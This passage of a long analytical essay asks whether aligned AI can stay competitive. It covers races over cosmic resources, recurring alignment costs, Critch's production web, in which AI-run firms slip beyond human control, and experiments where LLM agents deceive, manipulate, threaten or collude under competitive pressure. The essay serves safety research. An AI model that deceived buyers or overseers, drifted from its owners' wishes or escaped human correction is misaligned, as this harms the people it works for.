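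A and B can't rely on restraint without an enforceable agreement. Suppose both promise to burn only 0.01. If A secretly burns 0.09 instead, it takes 90% of the second galaxy and ends with 1.31, while B ends with 0.59.

Greenblatt thought, without much confidence, that a player could send an enormous number of probes at close to the highest possible speed using a very small fraction of its resources, so burning more would gain almost nothing. Dai replied with a language model's argument that the energy a probe needs grows without limit as it approaches the speed of light. Another participant objected that the last gains in speed are too small to matter.

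Raising a probe's speed from 99.9% to 99.99% of the speed of light takes about three times the energy. Over ten billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of space, the faster probe arrives about nine million years earlier. Tripling the energy again saves only about 900,000 more years, but even a small lead could matter if the first to arrive keeps everything.

Dai conceded that the physics argument wasn't conclusive and suggested that players could send more ships instead of faster ones. His contest assumes that sending more ships works well, because doubling a player's effort doubles that player's weight in the division. If we vary that assumption by raising both efforts to a power *r* before calculating the shares, each player burns *r*/4.

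| Power *r* | Burned by each player | Each player's final holding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| 1 (Dai's contest) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Greenblatt's guess corresponds to a power close to zero. Nobody in the exchange had worked out an estimate for real space travel, so the contest shows how waste could arise but not how much to expect.

Dai's view came partly from a model in the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), in which colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Hanson assumed that nobody can enforce property rights over empty stars, so whoever arrives first keeps them. He also assumed that colonists differ in their values, that each colony chooses its own strategy, and that the process lasts long enough for the fastest strategies to dominate the frontier.

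In a simplified form of his model, a colony that has grown for a time *s* founds

*G* = *R*(*s*)/(*C* × *A*)

new colonies, where *R*(*s*) is the resources it has built up, *C* is the cost of a seed and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. Suppose one seed in a thousand survives and a colony can afford a million, so that *G* is 1,000. If its resources double every year, it could leave about ten years earlier and still found one new colony. Colonists who leave earlier get ahead of those who wait, and their descendants become the new frontier. This continues until *G* falls to 1, so that each frontier colony grows rapidly, spends what it has on seeds and leaves an average of one successor.

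In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry have no use for resources that can't support rapid growth, so a region could still contain large amounts of unused material after the frontier has passed. Hanson says that perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis is its limited attention to slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who might use that material. He also leaves coordination between colonies for later work, but says that how our descendants treat their environment will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

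### Contests that favour bad values

Races and arms build-ups can leave everyone worse off than some available alternative. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith separates these negative-sum contests from ones that put good values at a disadvantage even when nothing is wasted. He thinks people often confuse the two, although they call for different remedies. Everyone in a negative-sum contest has a reason to end it by agreement, and he is optimistic that better technology will make many such agreements possible. Agreements help much less when one side wins because of what it values.

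Dai's button game is one of the harder cases even though it includes a chance of ruin. The players already avoid it, and A has nothing left to offer that would make B give up its advantage.

Carlsmith's main example is a "locust-like" value system, held by agents that want only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser wants resources to make something, so it has a reason to preserve them. If burning a galaxy let its owner reach the next one 1% faster, people and the paperclip maximiser could agree not to do it. Locusts would refuse, because they want to burn galaxies. They would also enjoy an arms race, so nobody could persuade them to keep smaller arsenals.

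If a locust replaces one player in Dai's contest, it burns its entire half of the first galaxy, because it cares only about capturing the second. The best reply for the other player, A, is to burn about 0.21. A then gets 29% of the second galaxy and ends with 0.59, compared with 0.75 against an ordinary rival. A could copy the locust's strategy and win an equal share of the second galaxy, but it would end with only 0.5 because it would have to burn its whole half of the first, which it also values.

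Carlsmith lists more ordinary advantages too. An agent that doesn't care whether its successors share its values can skip the work of making sure they do. An agent that never considers whether its methods cause suffering can act sooner, even if it would be horrified once it did. He also warns against assuming that liberal societies will always compete well because they have for about a hundred years. That record is short and covers few of the possible political systems.

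Carlsmith admits that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", since he can choose whichever rival values would do best against good ones. It would be very surprising if the strategy-stealing assumption held against every possible set of values, but real competitors will have only some of them. A rival might have its own scruples, or its own vulnerable people to protect. There may not even be a single ranking of competitiveness, since the winner can depend on the setting. Carlsmith gives the example of a shark, which beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

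Greenblatt considers strongly locust-like values unlikely among the parties who will negotiate. That is plausible at the start of a contest, when people choose which AIs to build, but selection pressure could change it later. An agent that begins to value growth for its own sake may gain a slight edge over one that values it only as a means, and repeated competition would favour agents that value growth even more. In Hanson's model, for example, many colonists might at first prefer a slower race and could agree to one. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier are those who care most about staying there, and they no longer want an agreement.

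Carlsmith isn't certain that a world of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, and consciousness might come with the intelligence this requires. He finds it harder to believe that they would keep pleasure or kindness to the weak. He thinks the chance of a terrible outcome is high enough that people shouldn't simply let competition run unrestricted.

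### Speed, distance and defence

Carl Shulman had earlier argued that locusts would gain very little advantage from their values. He imagined two civilisations that start colonising the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to create many happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could travel almost as fast as the Locusts, claim the most distant galaxies they can reach, and only then start spending resources on happiness.

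Each probe would need an instruction to do this later. Shulman estimated that the instruction might add one part in a billion to the probe's stored data, and that the extra load might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Chance events such as collisions with meteorites would matter far more.

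The expansion of space puts all but a limited region permanently out of reach, so the race ends before this tiny handicap can become decisive, as it eventually would in an endless universe. The Eudaimonians would copy some wasteful methods early on, when extra speed wins many new galaxies. They could stop as fewer galaxies were left to win, and they would have no reason to burn the last ones they reached.

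Hanson agreed that patient colonists could do this if they controlled a large part of the original frontier, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. He expected error-correcting codes to protect the instruction from the kind of mutation that drives evolution. His reply depends on aligned AI that can keep its aims for billions of years. If such AI is possible, the reply answers much of Hanson's worry about selection, but it doesn't help people who want to think for a long time before launching anything.

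Another objection to Shulman was that colonists might have to use all their resources to defend the galaxies they reach. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* thought this unlikely, putting the chance that space favours defenders at about 80%. Targets in space are far away and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first could protect them with a small fraction of the resources there. On this view, letting locusts compete freely would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average.

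The comment that gives these reasons also includes a major counterargument: the most efficient structures in space might move too slowly to dodge an attack, so defending them would take a lot of resources. Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently that space warfare favours defenders, and their confidence surprises him. By contrast, an essay in Nautilus argues that colonising space could make human annihilation more likely.

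Even if defenders have the advantage, it protects only what they already hold. In Hanson's model, the first colonists at a star also keep it, and they still burn resources to get there first. A strong defence may make the race more intense, because latecomers can't catch up by conquest. The 80% estimate therefore supports the claim that locusts would lose little only if Shulman or Greenblatt is also right that racing uses few resources.

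A secure defence would also protect bad regimes. Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk pointed out that if distant colonies began to cause great suffering, nobody could fight a just war to stop them. Once the probes have left, it may be too late to change what they build.

The commenter who gave the 80% estimate treated vacuum decay separately, because it destroys resources without giving them to anyone. Based on what the best-informed people had told them, they put the chance that agents in our universe could cause it at about 40%. If they can, even a well-defended majority could face Christiano's threat from a minority with 1% of the world's resources.

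## How a costly solution can end in loss of human control

People could lose control of the economy even if aligned AI existed, nobody made threats and every owner got good advice. It would be enough for aligned AI to cost more than unaligned AI, and for that extra cost to affect which competitors grow.

A market might have a hundred freight brokers instead of two. Ninety-nine use an aligned AI that consults managers before committing the firm to anything. The hundredth buys a faster system that consults nobody, and the firm's owners can't say exactly what its goals are. The firm wins orders and uses the profits to lower its prices. Some rivals shrink, and others buy the same system because their owners would rather have a firm they barely direct than no firm. Each switch puts more pressure on the firms that haven't switched. After some years, managers direct very little of the trade, although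 no owner chose this outcome and most would have voted against it at the start.

The human-directed share falls here both because firms that keep their managers lose business and because other firms drop their managers to avoid losing it. The second process can be much faster, since a firm can replace its software in a week, but a rival may need years to outgrow that firm.

In the comments on his 2019 post, Christiano said his list of failures should also include people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Even if researchers understand alignment, plenty of people may be working on something else, and whatever values that work produces will gain influence. The usual assumption that people start with 99% of resources is optimistic if it counts everything people own today, because some of those owners won't choose an aligned AI.

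But dropping the managers isn't always a loss of control. Greenblatt thinks it is fine to let AIs make the decisions, and that the important question is who gets to spend the profits. If the hundredth broker's AI pays its owners whenever they ask and lets them replace it, they still have their fortune even though they no longer manage it. They lose control only if the AI intends to use the money for its own ends, or if they can no longer change what it does.

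### The arithmetic of a recurring cost

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the cost recurs. Suppose actors with aligned AI hold 99% of all resources and everyone else holds 1%. The others' resources grow at a rate *g*, and the aligned group's grow at *g*(1 − τ), where τ is the fraction of growth that alignment costs. Each time the faster group doubles, its size relative to the aligned group rises by a factor of 2^τ. It starts 99 times smaller, so the two groups are equal after *n* doublings, where

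2^(*n*τ) = 99, which gives *n* ≈ 6.6/τ.

| Recurring cost τ | Doublings until the groups are equal | Years at 3% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 663 | about 15,000 | 663 |
| 10% | 66 | about 1,500 | 66 |
| 50% | 13 | about 300 | 13 |

At 3% annual growth, a 10% cost would take longer to matter than most states have lasted. If AI made the economy double every year, the same cost would make the aligned group lose its majority within a lifetime.

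A one-off loss of resources has almost no effect by comparison. If the aligned group loses 10% of its resources once and then grows as fast as everyone else, its share of the total falls from 99% to 98.9% and stays there. Even if it loses half its resources, its share falls only to 98%.

The size of the initial majority matters less than one might expect. Compared with starting from 99%, the aligned group loses its lead in about half the time if it starts from 90%, and starting from 99.99% only doubles the time. The decline is also easy to miss at first. With a 10% cost, the aligned share takes 35 doublings to fall from 99% to 90%, but only 32 more to fall to 50%.

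Christiano claims that an AI which cares more about the distant future gets only a one-time advantage. This holds if people decide once how much to set aside for the future and then invest it as fully as the AI does. But suppose everyone earns the same return *g* each year, and the AI reinvests all of it while people reinvest 90% and spend the rest. People's wealth then grows at 0.9*g*, exactly as if alignment reduced their growth rate by 10%, and they fall further behind the AI every year.

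Christiano later considered this case and thought the effect was very slow. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99% would lose about half of their share while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The simple calculation gives a smaller loss, of about 31%. Growth of that size is only about 13 doublings, so a recurring cost of 10% would raise the unaligned group's share from 1% to only 2.5%, and a cost of 50% would raise it to about half. Christiano's optimism is therefore still justified when the cost is recurring rather than one-time, if the cost is small and the period of rapid growth is limited. That period may well be limited, because 66 doublings would multiply the world's resources by nearly 10²⁰.

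### What the calculation leaves out

The two groups in this calculation never interact, whereas real competitors tax, fight, copy and trade with one another.

Governments could offset a 10% alignment cost by taxing the faster group's growth at 10%, provided they could identify its members and collect the money. Christiano points out that taxes already move far more from high savers to low savers than the small differences he was discussing. Firms might move to places with low taxes, but he expects that to happen even more slowly.

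Force could end the contest long before the groups were equal. A 99% majority could ban the faster systems, or a well-armed 1% could seize what would otherwise take it centuries to earn. Christiano thinks expropriation in war typically shifts wealth much faster than differences in saving do.

The calculation is far too optimistic because it leaves out imitation. Suppose the two groups grow equally fast, but 5% of the remaining aligned actors switch each year because they fear falling behind. The aligned share drops from 99% to 50% in about 13 years. Actors may switch even when they wrongly believe that everyone else is about to.

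Trade can help or hurt the owners of slow firms. They can buy shares in fast firms and receive part of the profits, which would let them keep up without changing how their own firms operate. But their money also helps the fast firms grow, and the shares are worth little if nobody can make the AI in charge pay a dividend.

### Krueger's two teams and Greenblatt's race

In his exchange with Greenblatt, Krueger argued for the pessimistic view with a very simple model. Two teams of humans and AIs, A and B, both start with their humans in charge. The humans in A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The humans in B ask their AI for the same thing, but also ask it to make sure they stay in charge. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicted that A would survive and that its humans would no longer be in power.

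His prediction follows almost directly from the set-up. B's AI must choose from a smaller set of plans, so it can do no better than A's, and if it does any worse, B is eliminated because only one team survives. The model doesn't show how large the gap would be, or whether small gaps matter as much in real contests.

Greenblatt thought something like this was reasonable but wanted to change it. He asked why both teams couldn't survive, and whether B would lose power once or keep losing it. He also changed B's request so that its humans would ask the AI to maximize their expected power, without requiring certainty that they would stay in charge. This request is much easier to meet, since certainty about a very capable AI is hard to get. Finally, he replaced the weekly contest with the race between two AI companies described earlier, in which B's lead is equally likely to be anything from −3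 to +3 months. Company A only wants AI systems descended from its own to have power.

If alignment is free, B's AI can seek power in exactly the way A's does. It lets its humans decide how to use the resources in the long run, and spends a tiny fraction on keeping them alive. B then wins almost half the time. If alignment takes extra work, B's chance of winning with an aligned AI is

*P* = *p* × (*L* − *d*)/(2*L*)

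where *L* is the largest possible lead, *d* is the delay and *p* is the chance that the work succeeds. Greenblatt's figures, a one-month delay and a 50% chance of success, give one in six. B also has a one-in-six chance of finishing first with an AI that it failed to align, and A wins the rest of the time. Half of B's loss therefore comes from the delay and half from the failed alignment.

The result depends on how close the race is. If no company could be more than a month ahead, a month's delay would leave B with no chance. If leads could be as long as a year, B's chance would rise to 23%.

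Greenblatt thought the key question was whether the extra work ever ends. To see the difference in his race, suppose each new generation of AI needs another month of work, with another 50% chance of success, and A never stops.

| Generations that need alignment work | B finishes first | All the work succeeds | B wins with an aligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/24 |
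| 3 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |

Greenblatt expects the cost to end after the first success, because aligned AIs would help to align their successors. He admits that much of this work would mean trusting possibly unreliable AI systems in a great hurry, and that they might fail to align the next ones. He still counts this as a single loss. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence about how well AIs would align their successors, although that largely determines which row of the table applies.

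Greenblatt also objected to the label "gradual disempowerment". When B loses, it has either failed to align its AI or lost to people who didn't care about staying in control, which he regards as ordinary misalignment combined with a race. He says that an alignment tax doesn't by itself imply gradual disempowerment. If people refuse to accept a long-lasting tax, he thinks a slow drift in values is more plausible than the process Kulveit and colleagues describe.

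The objection is fair for B's failed attempts, which better alignment research would prevent, but it applies less well to A's victories. A's AI did what A's people asked, so there was no alignment failure to fix. The outcome is bad because those people were willing to give up control and competition rewarded them for it.

Greenblatt doubted that many powerful people would be willing, because they would lose power themselves. Krueger answered that leaders who refused for this reason would struggle to keep their positions. He said the winners would care about surviving the next few months, and would feel powerful even as they handed over more and more decisions. Once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, he argued, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for its humans to think something through is destroying itself. Greenblatt replied that he didn't expect humans to make every decision.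 They could let AIs run the organisation and still ask whether they were about to lose control of it.

Another participant in the discussion argued that people are the recurring cost. Company A employs one person for $5,000 a month and spends another $5,000 on five AI workers. Company B spends all $10,000 on ten AI workers. If each worker, human or AI, produces one unit, A produces six units and B produces ten, so investors prefer B and A eventually goes bankrupt.

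Greenblatt accepted that everyone might lose their job, but said that feeding humanity now takes only around 1% of world output, and that this fraction would fall as AI made the economy larger. The other participant thought food was a very low standard, and that keeping people as comfortable as they are today would take roughly everything the economy now produces. Both figures can be right. If output grew a hundredfold, maintaining today's standard of living would also take about 1% of it, but it could take a much larger share early in that growth.

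Company B's owners can still be human, so if B wins, A's employee loses their job but some people keep control. The participant therefore applied the argument to countries instead. A country that gives all its citizens an income might lose to one that spends everything on power. That contest could threaten even the owners, but only if the extra spending produces a decisive advantage before growth makes the income cheap to provide.

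### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had started a similar dispute in 2021. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, but no single person or machine is the cause. In some of them, companies adopt AI management assistants trained to run a business productively. Companies with more automation negotiate faster and handle more deals. They begin to trade mainly with one another in materials, construction, electricity and precision manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

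Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees something has gone wrong, the companies are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for people to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out, because the machines don't need them.

Critch calls the cause a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning a process in a group of agents that doesn't depend much on which agent does what. War and economic competition are his clearest examples. If one company in the web refused to automate further, another would take over its business and the process would continue.

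Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, didn't see why these stories required anything beyond ordinary misalignment, since the management assistants weren't pursuing their owners' goals. Kosoy accepted that a world with many AIs could raise further problems. AIs each aligned with a different person might reach outcomes bad for all of them. Aligned AIs might also have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, so they would need to be safe without being less capable. Kosoy suspected that no design could meet this requirement in its strictest form, in which case aligned AIs would need a considerable head start.

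Christiano raised the same objection. He agreed that competition would make companies produce and invest a great deal, but said this doesn't determine what anyone does with the proceeds. He argued that an aligned company could automate fully, join the same network of trades, grow as fast as the others and still pay its shareholders when they asked. He asked Critch what an aligned chief executive would decide as the company stopped benefiting people. Handing the company to an unaligned successor would be a failure of alignment. If the executive instead kept investing to stay competitive, Christiano saw no reason why the company couldn't remain responsive to its owners. When food and oxygen were running short, it could secure them just as it secured electricity for its factories.

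In Critch's description, an automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. The board then notices that the meetings are slowing the company down and tells the AI to hold fewer of them. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all companies kept their meetings, but a company that did so alone would be at a competitive disadvantage.

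Christiano said that such an AI is plainly misaligned, because it keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting further from what they really want, and that the purpose of alignment research is to prevent exactly this. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree, because very small imperfections can add up. If an AI has a 99.99% chance of making each decision as its owner would want, it has only a 37% chance of getting 10,000 independent decisions right, and practically no chance of getting a million right. The errors are a serious problem if they accumulate, but much less serious if an AI can notice and undo them.

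Another participant suggested that they were imagining different kinds of meeting. If a few people could bring the AI back into line in two days, it seems only slightly misaligned, and competition is leading the board to give up something that takes little effort. If the task took a large fraction of the effort that went into training the AI, it seems badly misaligned, and calling the process a meeting hides the problem. Critch's story works only if the meetings take little enough effort that the AI counts as nearly aligned, but enough that a company loses by holding them.

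Christiano also thought the stories contradicted Critch's earlier claim that reliability is so important in deploying technology that one could almost treat it as the only factor. In the production web, companies adopt less reliable systems because they are more capable, even though the shareholders end up with nothing. Critch answered that developers need a system to reach a certain threshold of reliability, not to be as reliable as possible. He expects competition to set that threshold. Companies will ask whether a system is reliable enough to preserve or increase their own advantage, which is a much lower standard than whether a world full of such systems would keep humanity alive.

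This answer explains why each company might deploy a flawed system, but not why the flawed systems would go on to take everything, which Christiano also asked about. He couldn't see why people who value power for its own sake would beat people who value human flourishing but still invest to gain influence. Critch replied that people who value flourishing would often find it easiest to invest in the most power-hungry organisations or copy them. Those organisations would then become more common, and could cooperate with one another because they shared the same goal.

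Christiano tested this with the example of widget industries in the United States and China. If the two industries shared their methods freely, they might together outgrow the rest of both economies. But an American firm that gave its methods away would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate the firm that gave them away. The same pressure that is supposed to create the production web would also stop its members from acting as a team. Critch thought firms could still make mutually beneficial deals, and left the matter for a later post.

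In the same discussion, a participant proposed a case with much less misalignment. In it, military leaders hand decisions to AIs that are honest and loyal but bad at bargaining. The AIs sincerely recommend commitments to retaliate instantly, the leaders agree, and a crisis sets off a war too fast for anyone to stop. These AIs fit Christiano's definition of intent alignment, which allows for incompetence. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly trust systems so poor at forecasting disaster. The participant was less sure, because leaders might assume that an AI that beats people at most tasks also beats them at this one, and competition would discourage them from checking.

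The replies to Critch are convincing on one point. In every version of the production web, someone accepts less alignment in exchange for speed, so the story would be less likely if alignment required a smaller sacrifice in competitiveness. Christiano drew this conclusion. We can therefore learn little from the stories about a world where alignment requires no such sacrifice, but quite a lot about one where it does.

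### Experiments on competition and deception

No experiment has tested the whole chain from a costly safeguard to a loss of human control. Researchers have tested whether AI becomes less honest when people select it for competitive success, which is an early link in that chain.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning versions. The other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in messages about items the models hadn't seen in training.

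| Percentage of messages with the problem | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
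| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The problem became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone, and another raised a bombing's reported death toll from 78 to 80. These models had been told to stay truthful, so they followed their instructions less faithfully as well as becoming less honest. Without such an instruction, a model that lies for a seller might be doing what the seller wants.

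Dishonesty and competitive success rose together less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama trained on choices alone, while the rise comes from Llama trained on comments as well. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about half, yet its sales pitches won hardly more often. On social media, Llama became more popular while spreading less disinformation.

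El and Zou also asked people to compare sales pitches, and the participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases. This is good evidence that the persuasive gains carry over to human buyers, at least in sales. But none of the simulated customers could return a product or warn other people about it. The main comparison is also with untrained models, so it doesn't separate the effect of competition from that of any further training on a model's own writing.

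In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), models could change their strategies without being retrained. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's contract, and each had a private profile listing its true abilities and costs. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who could also read the profiles. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its instructions.

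When nobody had told the agents whether they could deceive, revising their instructions raised the win rates of all six models from 2–10% to 20–48%. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%. Deceptive content also became more common in every model's bids, rising from 64% to 78% of turns for GPT-5. The agents had already made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions, so competition didn't create this behaviour.

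Ying and colleagues also told some agents to revise their strategies towards honesty. Gemini then won every contest and used deception in about 40% of its turns, compared with 82% without this guidance. But Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session after the honest guidance, compared with fewer than four without any guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as rhetorical effort, although their definition counts deceptive claims. These agents seem to have made more deceptive claims in fewer turns, so the experiment doesn't show how well a truly honest bidder would compete.

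The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which would mean that once most agents deceive, honesty can't spread among them. The agents revised their strategies only once, so this claim remains untested. Clients also couldn't check claims or remember past contracts, and either ability would make lying less profitable.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had no special training for competition and could not revise their instructions between contests. In 20 simulations, usually with four agents each, every agent ran a vending business for a year. Each agent started with $500 and instructions to be profitable, and could email its competitors. The researchers used an AI judge and the simulation's records to classify 2,583 of these emails from 13 models. They labelled 12.6% as misaligned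 because they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. Such emails appeared in every simulation.

An agent's odds of sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if it had recently received one from the same competitor. This held even when the researchers compared each agent with its own usual behaviour. The pattern resembles the imitation that the larger argument relies on, but the study is observational and can't show that one email caused another. The odds were also 1.58 times as high for agents low on stock, though this result weakened when other AI judges labelled the emails.

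Misaligned emails became less common as the year went on, whereas a steady race to the bottom would have made them more common. More capable models sent them about as often as less capable ones. Li and colleagues measured capability by how much each model earned when it ran a business alone, so this comparison doesn't show whether deception gave models an advantage over competitors.

Much of the misalignment they counted may have been carelessness. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, many of them about payments that the agent could have checked in its own bank records. They had summaries of the agent's reasoning for 131 of the false claims, and their main AI judge found no stated intention to deceive in any of them. But the summaries may have left out intentions, and 69 emails that had looked harmless turned out to involve knowing misrepresentation.

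The kind of pressure may matter more than the amount. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates online markets, some relying only on sellers' reputations and others adding a form of guarantee. With the guarantee, deception stayed near zero even when sellers faced higher platform fees or a debt crisis. In a price war, deception rose to about the level in markets without the guarantee. The paper attributes this to shrinking profit margins, which leave honest sellers with less of a cost advantage over dishonest ones. An honest seller can cut spending to cope with higher fees, but can't end a price war alone.

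## Coordination and enforcement in place of competitiveness

The optimistic case assumes that people must keep up with anyone who uses unaligned AI, but Christiano has remarked that a majority can also stop a minority without copying it. In the market of a hundred freight brokers, the ninety-nine firms that consult their managers don't have to match the hundredth firm's speed if they can persuade the government to ban its system. The size of the speed gap hardly matters as long as the ban holds.

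Christiano distinguishes between paying the alignment tax and reducing it. Enforcement makes everyone pay the tax, and how large a tax it can make them pay depends on the enforcement method.

### Laws and taxes

A law that binds every competitor can keep aligned AI in use even if it is much slower or more expensive than unaligned AI. If every broker must use an aligned system that makes customers wait an hour, none of them loses orders to another. Customers still have to wait, and some may turn to a broker abroad, so the law has to cover everyone who competes for the same thing. A national law might be enough for freight, but for military power the law would have to cover every country that could build the weapons.

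The government must also be able to catch violators. Suppose a firm saves *G* by skipping a safeguard, inspectors catch it with probability *p*, and the fine is *F*. The law deters the firm only if *pF* exceeds *G*. If skipping the safeguard saves $10 million and inspectors catch one violator in five, the fine must exceed $50 million. That won't deter a firm worth $30 million, because it can't lose more than it has. Inspectors would have to catch more than a third of violators, or the government would have to license systems before anyone could use them. Fines of any size also won't deter an owner who expects the AI to make it impossible for courts to punish them.

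Alignment is harder to inspect than pollution because nobody can directly observe what an AI is trying to do. Laws can more easily require things that inspectors can see, such as records, tests or a manager's approval. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. This would shift the burden of proof to developers, but the outside bodies would still need to understand the systems they judge.

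Regulators will probably need AI to enforce the rules, and so will the police and armed forces that back them up. An agency that refuses to use AI may fall behind the people it is supposed to restrain. Enforcement therefore doesn't entirely remove the need for competitive aligned AI, which must still be good enough to police a market even if it is too slow or expensive to succeed commercially.

A tax that cancels the advantage of unaligned AI is less drastic than a ban. The government could give the proceeds to firms that keep their managers, and a customer who urgently needs to ship a transplant organ could still pay extra for an instant quote. But the government has to keep measuring the advantage as AI improves, because a tax that is too low only slows the careful firms' decline. A tax also lets some people keep using the system, which is unacceptable if one copy could cause a catastrophe.

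### Bostrom's case for rules that bind everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison of bans and taxes in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), a paper about whether people can trust competition to lead somewhere good. He imagines people who exist as computer programs and can copy themselves. Some buy specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and eventually their decisions about how to live. Others prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient, so they lose out over time. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody conscious left to enjoy it.

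In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious but have no time for humour, love, games or art, because non-stop drudgery produces more. Bostrom calls those who still spend resources on such things "eudaemonic" agents. Their competitors might take everything they own and drive them to extinction. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive without falling in number while their share of the world's wealth shrinks, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Bostrom considers this second outcome a disaster too, because the competitors would use up resources that could have supported good lives.

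He doubts that anyone could prevent ruthless competitors from arising. Error-checking could stop accidental changes when a program is copied, but people would still change as they learned and grew. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure for an advantage. He therefore proposes to change what competition rewards by taxing the outsourcing of mental work and subsidising minds that keep their own abilities.

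An obvious objection is that people who value leisure can pay for it themselves. Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might not protect them:

- Powerful competitors might steal from them or lobby for unfair laws. Even if existing property were safe, the competitors could be first to claim everything in space that nobody owns yet.
- Eudaemonic agents or their descendants might gradually stop caring about the things that make life good.
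- A million people might all want good lives to exist in the distant future, but each might leave it to the others to pay.

Bostrom argues that a country that taxed its most productive agents would grow more slowly than one that didn't, so the same selection pressure would return at the level of countries. Governments that foresaw this might drop the policy before they fell behind. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcement. He thinks it could leave most people's lives largely undisturbed.

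Bostrom's conclusion depends on competition eliminating what people value, and he says there is no strong reason to assume either that it will or that it won't. The conclusion also requires a large handicap or a long contest. At a recurring cost of 1%, for example, a group of countries with 99% of the world's wealth would keep its majority for hundreds of doublings. If growth ends before then, or if Shulman is right that careful colonists can claim almost as much of space as reckless ones, the careful countries don't need to control everyone.

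Bostrom describes a way for eudaemonic agents to survive without a singleton at the start. A general war over resources might involve shifting alliances rather than two fixed sides. If agents could commit themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might bargain their way into the winning one and be safe afterwards. But he considers this a wasteful and risky way to reach a singleton, since the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton.

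### The dangers of control

Carlsmith also thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, but he spends more time on what could go wrong. To hold back locust-like values, an authority would have to stop people from creating agents with those values, or stop such agents from growing powerful. This might mean limiting reproduction, space travel, technical progress and weapons. Carlsmith compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

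Such an authority could become totalitarian, or stagnant and incompetent, like a guild that keeps newcomers out of a trade. Even a well-meaning authority might be brittle, because it would have to foresee changes in its environment, manage conflicts among its own members and keep its values from drifting, without preventing people from learning and experimenting. Carlsmith isn't sure this is possible. He also warns that people who favour central control tend to picture the version they like best, and may get a much worse one.

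The gradual disempowerment argument is another reason to worry about enforcement. An authority able to police every powerful AI would probably rely on machines to do it, and would then depend less on the cooperation of the people it was protecting. Most people could end up with no control over the authority that was meant to keep them from losing control to competitors.

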